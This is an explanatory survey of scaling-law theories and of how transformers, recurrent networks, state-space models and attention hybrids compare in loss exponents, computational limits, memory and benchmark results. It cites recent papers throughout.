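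Text often calls for near-certainty. After "New York Stock", the next word is almost always "Exchange". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this situation in a toy model, where a one-layer "student" network learns to copy the probabilities of a fixed "teacher". The student's weights soon point in the right direction, and after that its scores mainly need to grow. If β is the typical size of the scores, the exponent follows in a few steps:

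- When β is large, the student already gets most inputs right. The remaining loss comes from close calls, where the two best candidates are almost tied. The share of inputs that are still close calls shrinks as 1/β, so the loss does too.
- The slope of 1/β is proportional to 1/β². Training follows the slope, so β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β².
- A quantity that grows at this rate increases as τ^(1/3), so the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

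Doubling the student's scores halves the loss but takes eight times as much training. This holds only while the teacher's probabilities are sharply peaked and the student's scores are still much smaller than the teacher's. When the teacher's probabilities were flat, the toy model's loss fell much faster, almost exponentially.

In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) found the same exponent in a separate analysis of a one-layer network. They also found that gradually lowering the learning rate can move the exponent for the error rate from 1/3 towards 1/2, while the loss falls more slowly than the error rate. The exponent can therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the softmax.

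In the original explanation, the output softmax was the bottleneck. But in Pythia, a family of openly published transformers, the output scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, found that scores inside some attention heads (units that perform attention in parallel) kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3). They then trained a small Pythia model to match the raw output scores of a trained copy, which removed the output softmax from the training objective. The loss should have converged much faster if that softmax had been the only bottleneck, but it still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3, and some attention scores kept growing.

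This revision complicates the case that many networks share the same exponents, because xLSTM and Mamba have no attention softmax. They do have an output softmax, though, and in the toy models a single softmax that must learn peaked probabilities is enough to produce the exponent of 1/3. The theory could therefore still apply to recurrent networks if the output softmax becomes their bottleneck. The September experiments used only transformers, so they don't test this.

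### Width and depth

A network represents features of a text, such as "plural" or "French", as directions in a space with m dimensions, where m is the network's width. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but a model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, along with more abstract concepts. It therefore uses directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. An active feature also produces a faint signal for every feature it overlaps with, and these signals cause errors. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves this source of error.

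In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress lists of features and then recover them, using a training setting to adjust the amount of superposition. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it was weak, the networks represented only the most common features, so the loss depended on how often the others occurred. If feature frequency falls as rank^(−1.5), for example, the loss falls only as m^(−0.5). All four families of open language models they examined had strong superposition.

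The same crowding occurs in any language model whose vocabulary is much larger than its width, including recurrent models. We therefore have a clearer reason to expect this mechanism to apply beyond transformers than we do for the other two.

For depth, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that most layers make similar small corrections, each with its own error. Averaging ℓ independent errors divides the expected squared error by ℓ, as with repeated measurements. If the layers instead acted as small steps along one smooth path, the loss could fall as 1/ℓ³. The paper's evidence favours averaging but can't exclude other mechanisms that give the same exponent.

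The averaging may depend on attention. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, gave simplified transformers a set of labelled examples and the task of averaging the labels of the two most similar to a query. With softmax attention, the reducible loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every kind of data they tried. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. On the easier task of copying the label of a single match, softmax attention needed only one layer. Linear attention kept improving with depth on that task, but at a rate that depended on the data.

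The table memory in xLSTM closely resembles linear attention, but that may not put xLSTM in another class, because Peng's linear model had no nonlinear parts, whereas xLSTM has gates, normalisation and nonlinear feed-forward layers. The simplified softmax model also averages the layers' predictions by construction, which makes a 1/ℓ term much easier to obtain than in a real transformer, though Peng and colleagues saw similar signs after relaxing some of these simplifications.

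### From three terms to one exponent for compute

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ weights. If designers increase width and depth in proportion, the number of weights, N, grows as the cube of either one, so both errors fall as N^(−1/3). Training time can also be converted into data. When each step uses new text, and the learning rate and batch size stay the same, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, D. The loss becomes

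L = p / N^(1/3) + q / D^(1/3) + E

Training takes about C = 6ND operations. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when the first two terms are equal, which means that N and D should both grow as the square root of C. Each term then falls as (C^(1/2))^(−1/3), so

L − E ∝ C^(−1/6)

To halve the reducible loss, a developer would double the network's width and depth, which gives it eight times as many weights, and train it on eight times as much text. Together, these changes require 64 times the compute.

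### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore tested the formula on Pythia, on the Chinchilla experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, and on Farseer, a family of models that another group designed independently. They mostly fixed the exponents at their predicted values and fitted the coefficients. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

| Exponent for | Predicted | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
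|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time or data | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Width | 1 | no free fit | 0.87 ± 0.06 | not separable |
| Depth | 1 | no free fit | 0.97 ± 0.20 | not separable |
| Number of weights | 0.33 | no free fit | no free fit | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponent for time or data has the best support. The depth exponent is uncertain but clearly closer to 1 than to 3. Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction and Farseer's size exponent is about three below, so the agreement is good but not exact. Farseer can't separate width from depth because the two always increase in proportion across its models.

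The fits also leave out the ten Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer results with the highest loss. Liu and Gore exclude these because the formula should apply only after enough training. However, they chose the cut-offs that made the fitted values most precise, and didn't use a separate measure of when the formula should start to apply.

In their test of the compute exponent, the best loss at each budget fits C^(−1/6) almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curves used to locate those best points already assumed exponents of 1/3. The freely fitted exponents in the table give a fairer check. Combining them as in the derivation gives a compute exponent of about 0.16 for both Chinchilla and Farseer, close to the predicted 0.167.

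All three families are transformers, so the fits are evidence that transformers from different developers share exponents, but not that any other architecture belongs to the class.

### Do other studies measure the same exponent?

Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.154 is essentially the same quantity. Their formula also had a term for size, a term for data and a constant, and the size and data exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, combine to give 0.154. This is not independent evidence, because Liu and Gore's Chinchilla fit uses the same experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues later re-analyzed those experiments and raised the data exponent to 0.37, which would bring the compute exponent to about 0.18. One-sixth is within the range that different fits to these runs produce.

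Porian and colleagues' exponents, between 0.092 and 0.106, are harder to reconcile with 1/6. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute with an exponent of 1/6, about 90 times with 0.154, and roughly 700 to 1,900 times with Porian and colleagues' exponents.

The estimate of E could account for some of this. Liu and Gore's fit to Chinchilla gives an E of 1.76 and, at a budget of 10^20 operations, a reducible loss of about 0.79. An analyst who put E at 1.2 would measure an exponent of about 0.10 near that budget, and one who subtracted nothing, as Beck and colleagues did, would measure about 0.05. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low data exponent of 0.095 in Kaplan's 2020 paper.

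This shows only that a wrong E could have produced the difference. Porian and colleagues also used different training data, which could explain the difference on its own if the exponent depends on the data. Fitting the same formula to both sets of runs, with E as a free parameter, would be better than comparing the published exponents.

### The case that the text sets the exponent

Most theories of scaling start with the data. Text contains a few common patterns and many rare ones, and a network learns the common ones first. If the patterns' frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too, and its exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2024) develops a related account, in which networks first learn the directions along which the data vary most.

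*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* turns this general idea into a numerical prediction. To use a word n tokens back, a network needs enough training text for the link between tokens that far apart to stand out from chance. The link weakens with distance as n^(−β), where β now describes the text and has nothing to do with softmax scores. Chance fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of the number of training tokens, D. The longest usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty above E falls as n^(−γ). Putting these together gives

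L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Both γ and β can be measured without fitting the scaling curve. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. With these values, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes a fifth of the remaining loss. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers matched both predictions well over the range tested.

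A prediction with no adjustable parameters is stronger evidence than a fitted curve. But these experiments used only two datasets, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. The two predicted exponents also have uncertainties of 0.013 and 0.025, so the difference between them could be partly due to chance. Mamba models gave the same value of γ as transformers, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the scaling curves came only from transformers.

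Liu and colleagues object in their September paper that the analysis doesn't subtract the irreducible loss, which would make the measured exponents too small. The prediction may have the same problem, since γ also came from losses without that subtraction. The predicted and measured exponents could therefore agree even if neither is the true long-run exponent.

Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts are right at different stages of training. Early on, the model's probabilities are fairly flat, the softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent is about 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the data. Later the probabilities become peaked and the exponent rises to about 1/3. This fits the toy models, in which linear attention and weak superposition gave exponents that depended on the data. If so, small, short experiments would tend to favour the data account.

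Without an independent sign of when one stage ends, any result that doesn't fit the proposal could be blamed on insufficient training. Liu and colleagues estimate that if scores varied at random, the stage would end when their standard deviation reached about 4.5, and that matching the peaked probabilities of real text would require a standard deviation of at least 6.9. The threshold is only approximate, because real language scores don't vary at random in this way.

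Evidence from artificial text is mixed. Barkeshli and colleagues found that transformers scaled as power laws even when trained on data without power laws, such as random walks on a network of points, which fits the bottleneck account. But the exponents changed as the text became simpler, which is evidence against fixed exponents unless the simpler text moved the models into a different stage.

### Data and architecture in practice

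Some practitioners make a broader claim, that training data shape a model more than its architecture does. James Betker had spent about a year training generative models at OpenAI when he wrote the blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). He reported that his many training runs looked remarkably similar. He argued that almost any model with enough weights and training time ends up at the same point if the dataset is the same, and that the architecture only affects how efficiently it gets there.

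Betker doesn't specify how much is "enough", so an LSTM that needed a thousand times the compute of a transformer could still satisfy his claim. His post supports the idea that many designs would work in principle, but it reports a researcher's impressions rather than a controlled comparison, and it doesn't establish whether the other designs would be affordable.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tried to measure the contributions of models and data separately. They took model recipes published between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and datasets from the same period. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, is far larger and uses a trained filter to select text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han attribute most of the progress to data, but warn against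 concluding that work on models was much less important. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already made a similar argument, while noting that large laboratories had begun to adopt bigger changes to architecture.

GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both transformers, so comparing them mostly tests refinements within one architecture. Patel and Han also worked at a relatively small scale, where a change that raises the exponent, such as the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, has had little chance to improve performance. Their result therefore doesn't show that data determine the exponent.

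### Predictions for a new architecture

The two accounts agree about the comparison that researchers have made most often, and disagree about others.

| Experiment | If shared bottlenecks set the exponent | If the text sets the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different text | Late in training, the data exponent stays near 1/3 | The exponent changes with the text's statistics |
| New deep architecture with a softmax output, same text | Same exponent as a transformer, if the same mechanisms operate | Same exponent, if the network learns quickly to use the available context |
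| Architecture that avoids peaked softmax probabilities | The loss could fall faster | No improvement from this change alone |

The similar exponents of xLSTM and the transformer therefore don't show which account is right. A more informative test would be to train both designs on several texts with different values of γ and β, well into the stage where probabilities are peaked. If the exponents of both designs changed in the same way from text to text, the data would be the likely cause. If both stayed near 1/3 on all the texts, that would be the first good evidence for the bottleneck account from outside the transformer family.

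The old LSTM shows that neither account covers every network. It trained on the same text as the transformer and had a softmax output, but its exponent was lower. One possible explanation comes from Liu and Gore's formula, in which a one-layer network has a depth error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Another comes from the data account, which excludes networks that are slow to learn from the context within their reach, and these probably include shallow ones. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and neither account gives a test that would have distinguished the LSTM from xLSTM in advance.

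Researchers on both sides have suggested how an architecture might improve faster. Liu and colleagues propose that a model could choose among groups of tokens before choosing a token, which would avoid a single sharply peaked choice over the whole vocabulary. On the data side, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites an artificial language with a nested structure. Convolutional networks learn this language from less data than transformers do, because convolutional networks automatically apply what they learn at one position to every other. Nobody knows whether a similar advantage exists for natural language.

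## What can each architecture compute and remember?

Two networks with the same loss can differ in ability, as the MLP-Mixer's test scores suggested. Proofs about which tasks an architecture could perform with suitable weights can sometimes explain such differences. Transformers are limited mainly because one forward pass has too few steps for some tasks, while recurrent networks are usually limited by memory.

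### What universal approximation leaves out

State-space models, like ordinary networks, are universal approximators: in principle, they can approximate any continuous function from input sequences to output sequences as closely as one likes. Wang and Xue (2023) prove in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* that five layers are enough.

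The theorem puts no limit on the network's size. In the first construction, the number of units grows in proportion to sequence length. In a second construction, the number of units doesn't depend explicitly on the length, but the proof still shows only that some sufficient width exists.

Such a guarantee can have little practical value, as a lookup table shows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table listing the best next token for every possible 20-token text would have about 10^94 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network that stored this table would always give the best next token after those texts, but nobody could build it or collect enough examples to train it.

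Wang and Xue also prove that memory fades exponentially in the models they study, whose update rule doesn't depend on the input. If each step preserves 99 per cent of an earlier input's influence, 0.004 per cent is left after 1,000 steps. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, because the theorem allows a new and wider network for each target, while the fading happens inside one network as the text gets longer. We learn more about real designs from proofs that fix the network and let the text grow.

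### Too few steps to follow the swaps

Suppose that five cups hold five numbered balls, and a text lists pairs of cups whose contents change places.

| Swap | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cups 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cups 3 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cups 2 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A person would go down the list one swap at a time. A transformer that must answer immediately processes the whole list in parallel, using the same number of layers whether there are 10 swaps or 10,000.

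Some long tasks can be done in a fixed number of steps. If a text describes someone repeatedly flipping a light switch, the result depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a network can count them all at once. With swaps, the order matters. If the first two swaps in the table happened in the opposite order, ball 1 would end up in cup 3 instead of cup 5.

One shortcut is to combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine neighbouring rearrangements in the same way. Each round halves the list, so 8 swaps take 3 rounds and 1,000 take 10. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so any fixed number of layers will be too few once the list is long enough.

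Probably no cleverer method can avoid this growth. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of components that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The swap problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, which allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If a circuit of the first kind could solve it, the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that a transformer can't solve the swap problem in one pass depends on this conjecture.

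The limit could be too distant to matter in practice. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can track swaps if their depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. If each round of combining swaps took four layers, a 100-layer transformer could complete 25 rounds, enough to track about 33 million swaps. The paper also reports that the depth needed for successful training is close to what the theory requires.

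In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found that the transformers they trained needed more layers as the list of rearrangements grew. The same happened on an easier task that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Either transformers can't do everything such circuits can, or training failed to find the solution.

### Adding steps by writing them down

A chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removes the fixed limit on steps. After the first swap in the table, the model could write "3 2 1 4 5". On its next pass, it only has to find the latest arrangement and apply the next swap. The written text carries the result from one pass to the next, much as a hidden state does in a recurrent network.

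Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from chains of different lengths. The middle column gives rough sizes for an input of 1,000 tokens and ignores constant factors.

| Growth of the chain with input length | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What the transformer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little, with no known example of a problem where it helps |
| In proportion | 1,000 | Can follow any process with a fixed set of states, including the swaps |
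| With the square | 1 million | Can decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| With any fixed power | 1 billion, for the cube | Can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results assume idealised attention, slightly modified normalisation, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that transformers with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can also solve inherently serial problems if they write a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the longest chains are probably impractical because each step requires another pass through a large network.

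Trained models behave much as the theory predicts. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to find the combined effect of a list of 8 to 128 rearrangements of five objects. Each rearrangement was one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote the running result after every item solved the task at every length. Models trained to answer without these intermediate results did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Deeper models could handle longer lists before this happened.

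When He et al. erased a model's finished chain of thought and had it answer, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the level of guessing. Filler tokens didn't help. The model computes the final answer in a single pass, which has a fixed number of sequential steps regardless of how much filler is added. Earlier experiments found that filler sometimes improves answers, which is compatible with this result if those tasks needed more parallel work but no more sequential steps.

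The evidence from ordinary mathematics is harder to interpret. On the competition problems in MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These models clearly depend on what they write. But nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, and a model trained to reason in writing may never have learned to answer some of them directly. The drop therefore doesn't show that the problems need as many steps as the chain contains.

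### Adding steps inside the network

A looped transformer, like the recurrent transformer in Kaplan's 2020 paper, performs more steps of computation by reusing the same layers before it produces a token. This is one form of latent reasoning, meaning extra computation that isn't written out as text, and it could leave developers without a readable record of how a model reached its answer.

Earlier looped models were hard to train. In simplified form, each loop multiplies the internal state by a learned factor, adds the original input again and applies the transformer layers. If the factor is above one, the state can grow without limit. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) kept the factor below one and trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights, with the middle third of the layers repeated eight times.

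At all four sizes, the looped models beat ordinary transformers with the same number of weights and the same training data. A looped model with 770 million weights scored 25.07 on Core, a collection of language tests, nearly matching the 25.45 of an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion weights. The looped model needs much less memory but more computation, because it runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so each token goes through 3.3 times as many layers as it would without looping. By a rough count, it does about twice as much computation per token as the larger transformer.

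Prairie and colleagues also tested whether a model of 370 million weights gains more from looping or from training on more text, given the same training compute. At the smallest budget, looping scored lower on Core (15.2 versus 16.8), but at the largest it scored higher (20.1 versus 18.1). They didn't test whether a bigger transformer without loops would have used the same compute better, and they don't know whether the gains continue at much larger scale.

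In principle, a looped model could keep looping until it finished a long problem. In Parcae, the improvement in loss levelled off near the number of loops used in training, even when the model ran for twice as many. This may be because ordinary text contains few problems that need more steps, and earlier work on small artificial tasks did find gains from extra loops. Still, the Parcae result is a reason to doubt that developers can give a trained model unlimited depth just by running it for longer.

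### Recurrent models that can't track state

A recurrent network's hidden state can store the current arrangement of the balls and change it after each swap. Five balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough. Merrill and colleagues found that a one-layer recurrent network of an older type learned the task for lists of any length they tried. But the state-space models S4 and Mamba, like transformers, needed more layers as the lists grew, though often fewer than transformers did.

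The problem comes from the simplified memory update that lets these models train in parallel. In a state-space layer, it has the form

h(t) = A(t) × h(t−1) + B(t) × x(t)

where A(t) is a table of multipliers that determines what happens to the old memory. In Mamba, A(t) has entries only on its diagonal, so each number in the memory gets its own multiplier and none of them moves to another slot. Swapping two balls would require moving them. The combined effect of many diagonal tables also doesn't depend on their order, since 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2, whereas the result of a list of swaps does.

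S4 can mix the numbers in its memory, but it uses the same table A at every step, whichever swap it has just read. In both designs, a fixed-depth circuit can calculate the effect of the whole sequence without going through it step by step. A fixed stack of such layers therefore has the same limit as a transformer, if the same conjecture holds. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) proves this separately, even for networks whose numbers are far more precise than real hardware allows.

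Merrill and colleagues describe two repairs. One applies a nonlinear function to the memory at every step, which restores the power of the older recurrent networks but makes parallel training difficult. The other lets the full table A(t) depend on the current input. Such a model learned the task with one layer, and training can still combine neighbouring tables in parallel, as in the halving method for swaps. Merrill and colleagues left open whether it would work well for large-scale language modelling.

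The table-based xLSTM that performed about as well as transformers probably has the same weakness as Mamba, because its gates depend only on the current input and rescale the old memory without rearranging it. If so, the change that let the LSTM train in parallel also removed an ability the original LSTM had.

### Too little memory to copy a text

Copying a text requires no reasoning, but a network that reads the text once must remember all of it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) give the example of a recurrent memory made of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. The memory can therefore hold

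32,000 / 15.6 ≈ 2,050 tokens

if the tokens are random. A longer text is impossible to copy reliably, because there are more possible texts than possible states of the memory. Some texts must then leave the network in the same state, and it can't tell them apart when it starts to write. With just one extra token, even a perfect network of this size would copy a random text correctly only about once in 40,000 tries.

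Real text is partly predictable, so it takes less space to store. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token needs only about 2.9 bits per token to record what it couldn't predict, so a 32,000-bit memory could hold about 11,000 tokens. A larger memory would hold more, but any memory of fixed size eventually fills up.

A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps a record of every token. Jelassi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for copying. The network finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and writes the token that followed them. This method can fail when a phrase occurs twice with different continuations. The transformers they trained made errors under the same conditions, which suggests the models had learned a similar method.

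In experiments with strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn to copy as the best recurrent model did. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba and an LSTM failed on strings only slightly longer, while the best transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

Jelassi and colleagues then gave pretrained models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. Seventy random ten-digit numbers take up only about 2,300 bits, plus the names. The larger Mamba models had room for this information but hadn't learned to store it in a form they could use.

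The order of the input matters a great deal. In a related experiment, the models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and report what followed it. Recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the sequence came after the string, but handled them perfectly when it came first, because they could search for the sequence as they read the string and ignore the rest.

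### Work that grows with the square of the text

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) prove that some tasks require this much computation if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles is true. One such task is finding the two most similar documents in a collection. Going from a thousand documents to a million raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about 500 billion. Under the conjecture, no method can solve every large case in time that grows substantially more slowly than the square of the number of documents.

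Any design that takes less than quadratic time must therefore fail on some large enough collections, whether it approximates attention or replaces it. A single attention unit, with small networks before and after it, can solve a version of the task: deciding whether any pair exceeds a given level of similarity. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases, and doesn't establish how large a collection has to be before a faster design fails. Attention also isn't sufficient for every task that an ordinary program can solve in quadratic time. For example, one-layer transformers can't solve a certain problem about matching triples unless they are very large.

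### When models can take notes and use tools

Most of these proofs cover a network that reads a text once and answers without outside help. General AI only has to match skilled people, who also lose track of long lists of swaps without pen and paper. A model that can run code could write a few lines to apply the swaps. The transformer's limit on steps then affects how much computation the task takes, because each written step requires another pass through the network, while a program can do the same work with far less computation.

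Notes solve less of the problem for recurrent models. If the model no longer has the phone book in memory when the question arrives, writing notes can't recover it. The model has to reread the book or run a search. Rereading would turn the hard version of the lookup task into the easy one, because the model would already know which name it needed. Jelassi and colleagues similarly note that people can memorise very little but can translate a whole novel if they can look back at it. They recommend giving state-space models an attention-like way to retrieve text, and developers have since built many such hybrids.

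Re-reading works less well when the details that matter can't be identified in advance. To find the most similar documents in a collection, a recurrent model could re-read the whole collection once for each document. That would take about as much work as comparing every pair, so the model would lose its speed advantage on this task. A program faces the same quadratic limit, but each comparison takes very little compute.

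These theorems don't rule out general AI for either family once a model can write, re-read and run programs. They matter more for the affordable-cost claim, because a design that needs thousands of extra passes or readings may be too slow or expensive to use. It is unclear how often real work requires so many. The way a task is written can also affect its difficulty. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is as hard as following swaps when each move gives only the starting and target squares, but standard notation, which also names the piece, may make it easier.

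## How have the alternatives fared in large models?

Developers have scaled hybrids to hundreds of billions of weights, and in several published comparisons hybrids match or beat ordinary transformers on most tests. Models with no attention have a weaker record. At about 8 billion weights, they do as well as transformers on many language tests but often fail to retrieve an exact detail from a text, as expected from the theory of fixed memories.

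### A comparison at eight billion weights

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compares a transformer, a hybrid and a model built on Mamba-2, a faster successor to Mamba. Each model had a little over 8 billion weights and was trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same settings. Each run took about 1.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate, roughly twice as many as the largest xLSTM run.

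The hybrid had 56 layers. Half were feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Of the 28 layers that carry information between positions, 24 were Mamba-2 layers and only 4 used attention.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 short language tests, average | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| 9 long-document tests, average | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
| 13 artificial retrieval and tracking tests, average | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
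| One of those 13, finding an item among many similar ones | 58.0 | 5.5 | 96.0 |

Some early gaps shrank with more training. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25, while the transformer scored 46. When Waleffe and colleagues had the models rate the text of each answer instead of picking a letter, Mamba-2 scored 38 and the transformer 39. Mamba-2 had the knowledge but hadn't learned to connect an answer to its letter. By 3.5 trillion tokens, it was only 1.4 points behind on the standard format.

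More training helped Mamba-2 less on the phone-book task that Jelassi and colleagues devised. The transformer found the right number almost every time in phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training passages. Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500 tokens after the shorter training run and was still unreliable above 1,000 after the longer one. Its wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, so it had kept an approximate record of the entry. The hybrid was near perfect up to 5,500 tokens, and a version trained further on long passages handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

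The hybrid probably did so much better than Mamba-2 because its attention layers keep the phone book's entries separate. A shortage of memory doesn't explain the gap. The published settings imply that the Mamba-2 model's memory holds about 59 million values, however long the text is. The hybrid's Mamba-2 layers hold about 25 million, and its four attention layers add 8,192 for each token, which brings its total to about 59 million at 4,096 tokens. With shorter phone books, the hybrid stores less than the Mamba-2 model and still finds the phone number.

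On longer texts, the hybrid and the transformer are closer than their average scores suggest. In versions extended to 32,000 tokens, the hybrid led on the artificial tests by 69.9 to 56.5. Almost half of that lead came from a single test, on which the transformer scored 0.35 because it often copied the answer from the worked example. On the long-document tests, the transformer led by 45.6 to 44.2, mainly because it was better at answering questions that draw on several documents. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfered with the recurrent layers. They also note that the benchmark's developers had optimised most of the prompts in these tests for transformers, and that small changes in wording affected the hybrid more.

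### How much attention does a hybrid need?

Waleffe and colleagues chose the number of attention layers by training small hybrids with different proportions of them. The loss was lowest when about 8 per cent of layers used attention. But loss mostly reflects short-range prediction, so it may be a poor guide to how much attention a model needs for retrieval.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 340 million or 1.3 billion weights and measured language ability and recall separately. The models used six kinds of recurrent layer, and the share of attention ranged from none to one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. As that share rose, scores on ordinary language tests hardly changed, but recall improved considerably. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer. Waleffe's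 hybrid, with 24 recurrent layers and 4 attention layers, has a ratio of six to one, the least attention in that range.

They also found that the recurrent layer that works best alone isn't necessarily the best one in a hybrid. Layers that could control what they forgot did better, and recent designs have concentrated on this. In xLSTM's table memory, if a text gives someone's phone number and later corrects it, the old number may fade, but it stays mixed with the new one. The "delta rule" removes the old entry first:

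S(t) = S(t−1) × (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

Here S is the table, k the key, v the new value, I the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and β a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fully the new value replaces the old. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, a query with the same key returns exactly v. Entries with overlapping keys also change, so stored values can still interfere with each other.

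The delta rule also lets information move between slots in the memory, which Mamba's diagonal table of multipliers can't do. But swapping two slots exactly, as the cup-and-ball task requires, would take a β of 2, which is outside the range that Wang and colleagues give.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, combined a refined delta-rule layer with attention and claimed to have the first such hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons. They trained the hybrid and a transformer, each with 48 billion weights, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 73.8 on MMLU against the transformer's 71.6. On eight tests with texts of 128,000 tokens, it averaged 54.5 against 52.2, although it scored lower on three. A hybrid with an older delta-rule layer averaged 51.2, below the transformer, so the choice of recurrent layer matters as well as the amount of attention.

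*Kimi Linear* compared several ratios of recurrent to attention layers and found that three to one gave the lowest loss. A seven-to-one ratio gave similar training loss but much higher loss on text unlike the training data. A one-to-one ratio gave about the same loss on such text as three to one but took more compute to run. The all-attention version did poorly, so the recurrent layers apparently improved more than speed.

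As with xLSTM, the developer was testing its own design. But in a smaller set of scaling experiments, Zhang and colleagues carefully tuned the training settings for the transformer and reused them for the hybrid, so any bias from the tuning should have favoured the transformer. The hybrid still reached the same loss with less compute.

### The largest hybrids and mixture of experts

By 2026, hybrids were no longer just research models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models, each with one attention layer in four. NVIDIA has built hybrids of Mamba and attention at increasing sizes, including one with 31.6 billion weights (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025) and another with 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). It kept the hybrid design for its October 2026 release, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

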